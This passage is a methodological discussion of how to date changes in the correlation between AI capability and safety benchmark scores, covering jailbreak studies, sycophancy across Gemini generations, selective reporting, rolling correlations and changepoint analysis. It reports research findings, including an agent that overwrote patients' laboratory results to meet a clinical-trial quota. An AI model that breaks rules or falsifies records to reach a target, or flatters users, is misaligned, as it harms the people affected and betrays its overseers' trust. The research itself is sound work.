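Both studies measured how resistance to jailbreaks correlates with model capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.31 for jailbreaks written by people, −0.43 for those written by another language model and −0.28 for GCG attacks. Wang and colleagues found 0.08 and 0.34. These figures might suggest that more capable models used to be easier to jailbreak, and that this reversed at some point between the two studies.

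That conclusion would be premature, because the two studies differed in almost every other way too. The 2024 study took its harmful requests from HarmBench, the 2026 audit took them from StrongREJECT, and they used different attacks. One capability score combined twelve benchmarks and the other combined two. The 2024 panel included Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat and several other small open-weight models. The 2026 audit had six OpenAI models in its original panel alone, and OpenAI's models scored near the top of the jailbreak test. Adding capable models with strong refusal training would raise the correlation regardless of when they came out.

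To bracket the date using these two studies, someone would need to run one of the tests on both sets of models and use the same capability score for all of them. This is still possible because many of the 2024 models have public weights. The new results would replace the original correlations.

### Successive generations of the same product

Comparing a developer's new models with its old ones under one protocol avoids some of these problems. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) did this for sycophancy, putting 350 prompts to eight Google Gemini models from three generations over about nine weeks. The prompts pressed the model to praise the user, accept a false premise or approve of bad behavior. Each model answered without special instructions, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer instruction to reason in steps. A language model then rated the sycophancy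 of each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

In Gemini 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, at 1.94 against 1.71. In Gemini 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash, at 1.46 against 1.53. If size is a proxy for capability, the negative correlation that Ren and colleagues found in 2024 may have persisted into Gemini 2.5 and then ended.

The reversal is fragile, however, because the gap is only 0.07 points and the judge's ratings may be unreliable. The Gemini 3.0 figure for Pro averages two variants, which scored 1.42 and 1.50. The better one, Pro Preview, was the judge, so it rated its own answers. A second judge, DeepSeek V3, gave lower sycophancy ratings than the Gemini judge by about the same amount in all three generations. This is some evidence against favoritism, but the check covered only about 54 answers from each Pro variant. The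 Gemini judge's ratings also correlated at only 0.23 with those of a small human panel, on 73 answers that Keough chose mostly because the judge's votes on them disagreed.

The reversal also disappears on the prompts that produced the most sycophancy. When users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities, and the models had no special instructions, the scores were:

| Generation | Pro | Flash |
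|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.15 | 3.66 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 3.19 and 3.29 | 2.64 |

Both models improved a great deal, but Pro remained worse than Flash by at least as much as before. So whether the relation between size and sycophancy changed sign depends on which prompts and instructions are included in the average.

A broader comparison covers nine product families. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave models 40 tasks in which they could reach a target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified, and one model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Each task came in two versions, one that demanded the target and one that only encouraged it. Four language models rated every run for severity from 0 to 5, leaving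 out any judge that would have rated its own run, and a median of 3 or more counted as a violation. The current version of the paper compares nine models released in 2025 with their successors, on the same tasks and with the same judges:

| Family | Versions | Violation rate, old | Violation rate, new | Severity, old | Severity, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | 1.56 | 2.56 |
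| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, smaller | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | 1.76 | 1.67 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | 1.47 | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | 1.96 | 0.92 |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | 1.68 | 1.37 |
| Qwen, larger | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | 1.49 | 1.18 |
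| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | 2.35 | 1.82 |

Five successors had lower violation rates and four had higher ones. Nine coin tosses would split five to four, one way or the other, about half the time. Only the changes for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than sampling error, and both are increases. More successors improved on average severity, which fell for seven and rose for two. The new Kimi and smaller Qwen models broke rules in slightly more runs, but their average severity was lower.

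The paper does not relate these changes to a capability score, so they do not measure correlation with capability. But successors are usually more capable than their predecessors, so if greater capability reliably reduced violations, most of the nine rates should have fallen.

The spread among the nine families barely changed between the old and new versions. The average violation rate went from 31.5 to 32.8 per cent, and its standard deviation from 17.3 to 17.5 points. Developers' models did not become more alike on this test, as they would have if everyone had adopted the same effective safety training. The families also kept nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the old rates and the new. A model's product family predicted its violation rate much better than whether it was the old or new version.

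Li and colleagues also compared larger and smaller models within a generation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a higher violation rate than gpt-oss-20b (36.2 against 28.8 per cent), while the larger Qwen3.6 model had a lower rate than the smaller one (28.8 against 43.8 per cent). The relation between size and safety was therefore negative for the gpt-oss models, released in 2025, and positive for the Qwen3.6 models, released in April 2026. This difference does not establish a change over time, because the pairs come from different developers and there is no evidence that either developer's own pattern changed.

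### Why a few models per generation cannot fix a date

With two models per generation, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, so the reversal between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 moves it by the largest possible amount, even though the two Gemini 3.0 models differed by only 0.07 points on a five-point scale. If size and sycophancy were unrelated, the sign would still differ between two generations half the time. Even a perfect correlation among four models in a generation would not be significant at the 5 per cent level, because four models fall into perfect order or perfect reverse order by chance one time in twelve.

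Testing each model more thoroughly does not make up for having few models. Keough reports a p-value below 0.001 for the change in the relation between size and sycophancy, based on 6,490 answers from the two generations. That many answers can establish that these particular models differ, but the sample for judging whether capability has come to predict sycophancy in models generally is still a handful of models from one developer.

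Even if the relation did change between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0, comparing the two generations could show only that the change happened sometime between their releases. The comparison could not identify the cause either, because a new generation can bring new data, a new size and new post-training at once. Keough suggests that Google may have changed its preference tuning method, but says that this can't be confirmed.

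Pooling developers increases the number of models, but nine families are still too few. Suppose someone added a common capability score and computed its correlation with the safety benchmark separately for the nine older models and their nine successors. If the correlation were exactly zero among the older models, it would have to be about 0.82 among the newer ones before a standard test counted the two as different.

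## Building a release-dated record from incomplete reports

An analyst can't date an onset from a handful of models per generation and needs scores for many models over several years. No single source has them all, so the analyst has to combine figures from developers, researchers and leaderboards. Differences between these sources can create an apparent onset even if the models haven't changed.

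### The table

The first step is to list the models under a fixed rule, such as "every general-purpose chat model from these fifteen developers since January 2023", before looking for any scores. Models without a score then stay in the table with a blank entry, which the analyst can count. A list compiled from published scores omits these models, so the analyst can't tell how many are missing.

Each model version gets one row. This one is invented:

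| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Halcyon 2, snapshot of 4 March 2025 |
| Developer | Halcyon Labs |
| Release date | 11 March 2025 |
| Capability score | 0.8 |
| Safety score | 71 |
| Source | Model card |
| Benchmark version | Release 1.1, 300 items |
| Prompt format | One question at a time, no examples, no tools |
| Scorer | Fixed rules, unusable answers left out |
| Test date | Not stated |
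| Run by | Developer |

If a second source gives a score for the same version, the analyst records that score in an extra row and decides in advance which of the two scores the main analysis will use.

The version is often the hardest entry to get right. Developers offer many models under an alias, a general name that they can redirect to a newer version. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the underlying model several times. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers and found that all offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each alias currently stands for. A score for "deepseek-chat" belongs to whichever version was running on the day of the test, so without a test date the analyst can't assign the score to a release cohort.

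Conversely, one model can appear under several names. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined 101,955 published results for 5,816 models, which required working out when labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" referred to the same model. It also recorded each score under five headings: the family of benchmarks, any composite index the score came from, the benchmark itself, the subset of items and the metric. These headings are useful for safety tests because one name can cover results that correlate with capability in opposite directions, as with the two halves of BBQ.

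Even the number of items in a benchmark may be uncertain. The original description of R-Judge gives 569 records, but Wang and colleagues found 571 in the files they downloaded, so they identified their copy by its exact release.

Prompt format needs its own column because the same model can score differently in different set-ups. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on four sets of safety items in four set-ups. One of these, map-reduce, which splits a task into parts and combines the results, lowered the measured safety rate by 7.3 percentage points. Suppose that in a hypothetical panel, safety is unrelated to capability and has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the more capable half of the models were tested in a set-up that raised scores by 7.3 points, the correlation between measured safety and capability would be about 0.27.

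Two papers that name the same benchmark may have run different tests. According to *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), 61 per cent of the code repositories for safety benchmarks need changes before they will run, and different researchers may make different changes.

Test dates can be misleading too. Wang and colleagues' data files have a "run_date" column, but the software filled it with a preset value, so it doesn't show when a test took place.

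### Leaderboards, papers and model cards

The three main sources have different weaknesses:

| Source | Coverage | Consistency | Incentive to omit results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | Many models, few safety tests | Good until the test or scorer changes | Low if the operator is independent |
| Research papers | A panel of models at one date | Good within a paper, poor between papers | Moderate, since striking results are easier to publish |
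| Model cards | The developer's own new models | Poor between developers | High |

Leaderboards would be the most convenient source, but the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that the best-known ones mostly cover reasoning, coding and mathematics. The models they list also change. On a leaderboard that measures how often models invent facts when summarizing documents, the top models had error rates of 1.3 to 2.9 per cent in one year's report and 1.8 to 5.4 per cent in the next. The second list contained different models, so these figures can't show whether models got worse.

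Cross-checking sources is rarely possible. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the model and benchmark pairs in their collection. They also examined 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and the scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of them. This threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Among all the pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2 per cent differed by that much.

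Most public scores on safety benchmarks come from third parties. In the same collection, 0.8 per cent of safety benchmark scores were reported solely by the developer, compared with 15.1 per cent of scores on benchmarks of AI agents. An analyst who relied on model cards alone would miss most of the record.

### How often developers report safety benchmarks

The *AI Index* compared what developers had reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It checked nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks of safety and related qualities, including BBQ, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Of the 63 possible results in each group, developers had reported 36 for capability and 5 for safety. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety benchmarks. GPT-5.2 was the only model with a StrongREJECT result, so developers' reports for these seven models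 provide only one data point for correlating StrongREJECT scores with capability.

Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine developers they studied do publish quantitative safety results, and six compare versions of their models. But these results often come from the developer's own tests, which haven't been run on other developers' models. None of the nine gives outsiders enough information to confirm that the model they can use is the one in the published evaluation.

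Reporting has also changed over time. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, rated 186 reports that developers published with new models. A report got 0 on a topic if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. The paper gives averages by quarter. Weighted by the number of models, they come to the following for the two topics closest to safety benchmarks:

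| Year | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Sensitive content, such as hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The typical report in 2024 and 2025 therefore gave no concrete result on either topic. Within 2025, the average for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter to 1.09 in the third, probably in part because different developers released models in those quarters. Some developers also changed how they reported evaluations. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Such a change could remove a developer from a series built from model cards and alter the correlation.

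The same paper gave sources published after release, most of them from third parties, an average score of 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports. These averages overstate the difference because the outside sources were found by searching for evaluations on each topic, so they would rarely score zero.

Interviews with developers suggest why results are missing. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others mentioned a lack of staff or of good tests. A blank in the table may therefore mean either that the result was bad or that nobody ran the test.

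Blanks also cluster by developer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the use of safety terms in model cards depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical characteristics. Cards from Meta and Google used more safety terms, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models used fewer.

### Mixing published and rerun scores

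In Wang and colleagues' audit, MMLU's loading rose from 0.42 to 0.74 when reruns replaced the developers' scores. The square of a loading is the share of a measure's variation that the component accounts for, so the component accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in MMLU scores before the reruns and about 55 per cent after. The comparison covers only 18 models, so some of the difference may be chance, but differences in how developers ran the test are a likely cause.

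This matters for dating because noise in capability scores weakens their correlation with anything else. Suppose, in an invented series, that the true capability correlation is 0.50 in every year. Half the variation in developers' capability scores comes from differences in test set-up, compared with 5 per cent in the reruns. The analyst would then observe

- 0.50 × √0.50 = 0.35 with developers' scores
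- 0.50 × √0.95 = 0.49 with reruns

If the table used developers' scores for 2024 models and reruns for 2025 models, the correlation would seem to pass 0.40 in 2025.

Correcting for differences in set-up is difficult because developers seldom describe theirs. Reuel, Chim and colleagues compared 180 model and benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. Outsiders had reported 16.6 per cent of basic settings, such as the maximum length of an answer, and developers had reported none. Analysts should therefore record who ran each test and calculate the series separately for developer-reported and rerun scores. If an onset appears only when the two are combined, the change of source probably explains it.

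### How selective reporting creates a false onset

Selective reporting means that whether a score gets published depends on what the score is. Take four invented models:

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 |
| B | 1 | 90 |
| C | 3 | 50 |
| D | 3 | 90 |

The correlation across all four models is 0. If model C's developer withholds its safety score of 50, the correlation across the remaining three is 0.50. If model A's developer also withholds its score of 50, the two remaining models both have a safety score of 90, and the correlation is undefined because the safety scores don't vary.

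Now suppose that four models like these come out every half-year. Until the end of 2024, independent researchers test all of them. In January 2025 developers begin to report the benchmark in model cards, the researchers stop testing, and the developers of capable models publish only good results:

| Release cohort | Scores in the record | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | A, B, C, D | 0 |
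| Second half of 2024 | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| First half of 2025 | A, B, D | 0.50 |
| Second half of 2025 | A, B, D | 0.50 |

The correlation in the record begins exactly when the benchmark entered model cards. Only developers' reporting had changed, but a reader might conclude that they had started training for the benchmark.

Withholding low scores raises the correlation in this example only if developers of capable models withhold a larger share of their 50s than developers of weak models do. If both withhold the same share and there are many models of each type, the correlation stays at zero as long as some 50s remain. If only developers of capable models withhold 50s, and they withhold a share q, the correlation is q / (2(2 − q)). Withholding half of them gives 0.17, and reaching 0.40 takes about 89 per cent. Moderate selective reporting would therefore distort the correlation in this example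 without making it strong. If only developers of weak models withheld low scores, the correlation would turn negative, which could hide a real onset.

Developers can also run a test several times and publish the best result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a version of this in which each developer's published score is its highest so far. If a model's ability stayed constant over twelve such tests, its published score would be about 1.6 standard errors too high on average. Because the practice is built into the simulation, this result isn't evidence of how common it is. The surveys of real reporting can't measure selective reporting either, because they don't include unpublished scores.

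### Filling the gaps

The best remedy is to test the unreported models, preferably in a fixed-protocol rerun that also covers the reported ones. In the example, testing model C would bring the correlation back to zero. If testing every model costs too much, a random sample of the unreported models would show whether they score lower than the reported ones.

Reruns have problems too. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or may discourage it. Developers can also change a model's standing instructions or add a safety filter without altering the model itself, so a 2024 model tested in 2026 may look safer than it was at release. Companies that host other developers' models don't always disclose whether they have compressed them, so a rerun through one of these companies may not test exactly the same model.

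A second remedy is to model the decision to report. Suppose that ten capable models would score 50 and only five of those scores are public. Counting each published score twice gives this group its proper weight, but the analyst needs evidence beyond the published scores to know that half are missing. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues modelled how the detail of reporting varied with the year, the type of organisation and whether the model was open. A similar statistical model could supply weights if such factors explained which scores were missing. If developers decide whether to publish a score based on the score itself, the analyst needs outside tests of at least some unreported models. If none of the ten scores is public, weighting can't correct for their absence.

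The analyst can also calculate how much the missing scores could change the correlation. If model C's score could be anything from 0 to 100, the correlation across the four models could range from −0.34 to 0.65, so the published record would be compatible with either an onset or no onset.

Wang and colleagues did this for two models that had no AgentHarm score, trying all 10,201 pairs of values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, after adjusting for capability, was 0.72 without the two models. With them, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.78, so it stayed positive whatever the missing scores were. Statistical uncertainty was a bigger problem. When both missing scores were 0.90, the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.22 to 0.90. The method works best when few scores are missing, because five would require more than ten billion combinations at this resolution,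 and the range of possible answers widens as more scores are missing.

Gaps can also occur within a single model's results. On InjecAgent, some models often produced output that the scorer couldn't use. The share of usable output ran from 38.7 to 100 per cent and correlated with capability at 0.55, so weaker models had more gaps. Wang and colleagues scored every model in three ways: leaving out unusable outputs, counting them all as safe, and counting them all as successful attacks. For 18 models, the audit also prints the developers' own GPQA figures, which can stand in for a capability score:

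| Unusable outputs | Safety of Llama-3.1-8B | Safety of o3-mini | Rank correlation with GPQA, 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 31.9% | 87.3% | 0.30 |
| Counted as safe | 73.7% | 87.3% | 0.23 |
| Counted as successful attacks | 12.3% | 87.3% | 0.56 |

The models and their answers are the same in every row. If a new release of the scorer started counting unusable outputs as successful attacks, the correlation would rise from 0.30 to 0.56.

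Once a developer withdraws a model that it offered only online, outsiders can't put new questions to it or repeat old ones in a different format. If somebody saved its answers, researchers can still rescore them with newer software. A published total is much less useful, since nobody can break it down by item or recalculate it with another metric. Even detailed records may not show why a test failed. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell from theirs whether the failure of Command-R, one of the two models without an AgentHarm score, came from the model or from the service that relayed the requests. They left its score blank, and nobody could fill in such a blank for a withdrawn model.

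Open-weight models remain testable as long as someone keeps a copy, so reruns of older cohorts will contain a larger share of open-weight models than reruns of recent cohorts. This difference could itself change the correlation. An analyst can check for this by repeating the whole series with only open-weight models.

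## Rolling correlations and how many models they need

Once the scores are in a release-dated table, an analyst can plot how the capability correlation changes over time. The usual method is a rolling correlation, which recomputes the correlation in a window that moves along the release dates:

1. Sort the models by release date.
2. Choose a window, either a number of models, such as 20, or a length of time, such as six months.
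3. Compute the rank correlation between capability and safety scores in the first window.
4. Attach a confidence interval.
5. Move the window on by one model or one month, and repeat until the record ends.

Here are six invented models in order of release:

| Model | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60 |
| B | 4 | 50 |
| C | 1 | 55 |
| D | 5 | 58 |
| E | 3 | 52 |
| F | 6 | 64 |

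With a window of five models, the correlation is −0.2 for A to E and 0.6 for B to F. The two windows share four models, so the whole jump comes from dropping A and adding F. A window of five is too small to use in practice, but a single model can also noticeably change the correlation in much larger windows.

### Intervals and the number of models

A correlation can't go above 1, so the sampling error around a high correlation is lopsided, with more room below than above. The Fisher transformation largely removes this problem by converting the correlation r to

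z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. To get a 95 per cent interval, the analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts both ends back to correlations. For a correlation of 0.5 among 20 models, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.24. The interval for the correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.77, so the true value could be close to zero or very high.

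The same transformation can compare two release cohorts. Suppose each has 12 models and the correlations are 0.2 and 0.7. The z values are 0.203 and 0.867, a difference of 0.66. The standard error of the difference is √(1/9 + 1/9) = 0.47, so the test statistic is 1.41. This is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, even though a rise from 0.2 to 0.7 would look large on a plot. If those were the true correlations, a test on two cohorts of 12 would detect the difference only about 29 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 39 models per cohort.

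Rank correlations need slightly more, because their standard error is larger. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed an improved standard error for Spearman's version, which multiplies the usual one by √(1 + r²/2). With this adjustment, the numbers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change are:

| True change in correlation | Models per cohort, Pearson | Models per cohort, Spearman |
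|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | 24 | 27 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 39 | 44 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 91 | 94 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 134 | 144 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 220 | 248 |

A rule of thumb in MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests* is that 8/r² observations give at least an 80 per cent chance of showing that a single correlation differs from zero, which comes to 50 models for a correlation of 0.4. Showing that the correlation rose from 0 to 0.4 between two cohorts takes nearly four times as many models in total, because both cohorts contribute sampling error.

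Few safety benchmarks have enough scores to date a change with rolling correlations. Even if the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study were spread evenly over three years, each half-year cohort would have only 32, too few for a good chance of detecting a rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.7.

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, examined how large a sample must be before adding more observations stops changing the correlation much. In one of their datasets, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274. They simulated samples that grew from 20 observations to 1,000 and recorded when each correlation entered a band around the true value and stayed there. They concluded that in typical psychological research the sample should approach 250.

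The original code had a misplaced bracket, so its band did not match the paper's definition. In *corEvol*, nicebread published corrected code with results for both definitions. If the true correlation is 0.5, 80 per cent of samples have settled by 145 observations when the band extends 0.10 either side of it, and by 35 observations when the band extends 0.20 either side.

A rolling correlation does not become more precise as the series grows, because the window drops old models as it adds new ones. A 20-model window has about as much sampling error at the end of the series as at the start.

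### How far small panels can mislead

Wang and colleagues recomputed correlations as they added models to their audit, and two striking ones disappeared. R-Judge specificity's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 on nine models to 0.16 on 20. Its correlation with safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 on seven models, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless behavior and declining harmful tasks, but the correlation was 0.02 on 18 models.

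Chance can easily explain the apparent trade-off. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what theory predicts for two unrelated scores. The trade-off was between two safety scores, but a correlation with capability would be just as unstable on seven models.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.16 is harder to explain by random sampling, because the Fisher interval around 0.85 with nine models runs from 0.43 to 0.97 and excludes the later value. But the interval assumes that the nine models are a random sample, when they were the first ones tested. A rolling window isn't a random sample either, since it contains whatever models developers happened to release and test in that period.

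Even the larger panel was sensitive to its mix of developers. When each of the eight organisations was left out in turn, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety ranged from −0.22 to 0.39. Strong correlations can be more stable. For example, R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on harmless and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71, and this stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever organisation was left out.

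### Counting models or counting months

Developers often release models in bunches, which affects the two kinds of window differently. If four models come out in every quarter except one busy quarter, which has 24, a six-month window contains 8 models in quiet periods and 28 when it includes the busy quarter. For a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval is −0.32 to 0.89 with 8 models and 0.16 to 0.74 with 28. The curve will swing much more in quiet periods, even if the true correlation is constant.

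A window of 16 models gives the correlation an interval of about the same width throughout, but it covers a year in quiet periods and two months in the busy quarter. A bend in the curve therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time, and the year-long windows also contain more of the shared time trend. For dating, a window defined in months is usually easier to interpret, if the analyst sets a minimum number of models and leaves a gap in the curve where a window has too few. With either type, the plot should show how many models each window contains and what period it covers.

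Software defaults can also make rolling correlations misleading. IBM's *TSRunningCor function*, which computes running correlations in a database, sets its window by number of values instead of time, so it may not suit irregular series, according to its documentation. The function also uses shorter windows until enough values have accumulated, and missing scores shorten later windows. The start of the resulting curve can swing widely just because the first few correlations come from a handful of models.

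The order of models released on the same day is arbitrary, so the rolling window also needs a rule for them. The simplest rule is to add or drop them all together.

### Several variants of one model

The formulas above assume that each model is an independent observation. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* lists this among its assumptions for rank correlations, along with few tied ranks. Variants of the same model tend to score alike, so they aren't independent.

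Suppose that a 20-model window contains five families with four variants each. If capability and safety are unrelated, the sampling variance of the correlation goes up by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × similarity in capability × similarity in safety

where m is the number of variants per family, and each similarity is the correlation between the scores of two variants from the same family. If both similarities are 0.8, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92, so the 20 models provide about as much information as 7 independent ones. If both are 0.5, they provide as much as about 11.

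A large family can also pull the correlation toward its developer's own pattern. In Wang and colleagues' expanded panel, capability correlated with avoiding blackmail and leaks at 0.71 among five Anthropic models and −0.90 among five Qwen models. Each figure is very uncertain, but the plotted correlation could drop sharply if a window of mostly Anthropic releases were followed by one of mostly Qwen releases. Keeping one model per family, chosen by a fixed rule, avoids this but shrinks the sample. The alternative is to keep all the variants and resample whole families, as Desai and colleagues did.

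### Overlapping windows and false trends

With 120 models and a window of 20 that moves one model at a time, the curve has 101 points. But neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 models, and the 120 models can fill at most six windows that don't overlap. Fifteen consecutive windows above 0.40 are therefore much weaker evidence than 15 independent results.

Sampling error alone can make a rolling correlation vary widely. If the true correlation is 0.4 throughout, the lowest correlation among six non-overlapping windows of 20 models will typically be about 0.12 and the highest about 0.62. The full curve includes those six points, so its range is at least as wide. Because consecutive windows overlap, the curve moves gradually between those points, and the movement looks like a trend.

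One unusual model also stays in the window for 20 steps, and the curve can jump when it enters and again when it leaves. If 19 models show no rank correlation, adding a model that is the most capable and least safe gives a correlation of −0.14. Replacing it with a model that is the most capable and safest gives 0.14.

Climate research has a well-studied example of how hard such curves are to interpret. Rainfall over India tends to be lower in El Niño years, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm. *Sampling variability and the changing ENSO–monsoon relationship* (Cash, Barimalala and colleagues, 2016) plotted the correlation between rainfall and Pacific temperature since 1901 in windows of 21 and 32 years. The correlation was around −0.35 at first, between −0.5 and −0.7 from 1930 to 1970, and about −0.2 in recent decades. Changing a single year could move the 21-year correlation by more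 than 0.1. Researchers had proposed several causes for the shifts, including global warming and the influence of the North Pacific.

Cash and colleagues then tested whether the shifts could have arisen by chance. For each year from 1980 to 2011, they had 51 simulations that started from nearly the same observed conditions. They built 10,000 artificial 32-year records by picking one simulation at random for each year. The correlations in these records ranged from −0.73 to 0.47. The largest change in the real 32-year curve was about 0.4, and pairs of artificial records differed by that much about one time in ten. The real change was the largest of many possible comparisons within a century, so the chance of finding at least one that large is higher than one in ten. Cash and colleagues don't rule out a contribution from climate change, but their results show that sampling error alone could have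 produced the shifts.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they correlate activity between brain regions over short periods. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton (2024), in *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity*, found sliding windows in 79 per cent of the recent studies they surveyed, and argue that sampling error accounts for much of the apparent change in correlation. In their simulations, distinguishing a true correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.7 took at least two minutes of data, and distinguishing 0.1 from 0.3 took about 50 minutes. By the same standard of non-overlapping 95 per cent intervals, a window would need about 30 AI models to separate 0.1 from 0.7 and about 350 to separate 0.1 from 0.3.

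Laumann and colleagues recommend comparing the observed curve with a null model, in which the correlation never changes. For a safety benchmark, an analyst can shuffle the release dates while keeping each model's capability and safety scores together, then recompute the whole curve. After a thousand shuffles, the analyst can see how often a curve with no real change rises as much as the observed one. The analyst has to remove any trend in average scores first, because shuffling would otherwise destroy it along with the order of the models. Variants of one model should also be shuffled as a group.

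### What to use the plot for

A rolling plot is still useful because it can show what kind of change to look for. A single step, a slow climb, and a rise followed by a fall each require a different statistical model. The plot can also help find errors in the table, for example when the correlation jumps just as a new scorer is introduced or a single model enters the window.

No single window length suits every pattern. Short windows follow changes faster but add spurious fluctuations, according to *Assessment of dynamic functional connectivity in resting‐state fMRI*. Long windows can average out a brief change. Plotting the correlation at two or three window lengths chosen in advance shows which features depend on the length.

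However, the plot should not be used to date the onset. Even without sampling error, a sudden change appears as a ramp as wide as the window, because old models leave the window one at a time. Suppose 40 models come out each year at a steady rate. Safety is unrelated to capability until the end of 2024, and from 1 January 2025 the correlation among new models is 0.71, with the same residual spread as before. A 20-model window covers six months. Its correlation is about 0.22 when five of its models are new, 0.41 with ten, 0.57 with fifteen and 0.71 with all twenty.

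The date at which the curve crosses a threshold then depends on the threshold, the width of the window and whether the analyst plots each correlation at the window's last release or at its midpoint:

| Window | Threshold | Date by last release | Date by midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 models | 0.20 | Mid-February 2025 | Mid-November 2024 |
| 20 models | 0.40 | Start of April 2025 | Start of January 2025 |
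| 20 models | 0.60 | Early June 2025 | Early March 2025 |
| 40 models | 0.20 | Late March 2025 | Late September 2024 |
| 40 models | 0.40 | Start of July 2025 | Start of January 2025 |
| 40 models | 0.60 | Late October 2025 | Late April 2025 |

The estimates span 13 months, although the change took place on one day. Some fall before the change, which could lead an analyst to rule out the event that caused it. Plotting at the midpoint with a threshold of 0.40 gives the right answer here only because 0.40 happens to be the correlation when half the models in the window are new. With a different final correlation, the same rule would give a different date. A better estimate has to use the individual models' scores before any window averages them.

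## Changepoint analysis and the uncertainty of the date

A changepoint analysis uses the individual models' scores. It assumes that some parameter changed at an unknown date, fits the data with every possible date, and keeps the date that fits best. For an onset, the natural parameter is the slope:

safety = cohort intercept + b₁ × capability + residual, for models released before τ

safety = cohort intercept + b₂ × capability + residual, for models released on or after τ

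For each candidate changepoint τ (tau), the analyst fits the intercepts and both slopes by least squares and adds up the squared residuals. The estimate is the τ with the smallest sum. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a review of these methods in economics, call this a partial structural change model because only some of the parameters can change. Holding the others constant can make the estimates more precise.

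Some dates can't be used as changepoints because they leave too few models on one side to estimate a slope. In the lectures *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends excluding dates that fall within the first or last 15 per cent of the observations. In a three-year record with steady releases, that is more than five months at each end, so the method can't date an onset in the latest five months.

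Each cohort has its own intercept because average safety can jump without any change in slope. Suppose three models with capability scores of −1, 0 and 1 all score 50 on safety. In the next cohort, developers adopt a new safety method, and three models with capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 all score 60. Safety doesn't vary with capability within either cohort, yet a single line fitted to all six models has a slope of 3. With separate intercepts, both slopes are zero and the second intercept is ten points higher. Analysts can also date such a jump, but it isn't the start of a correlation.

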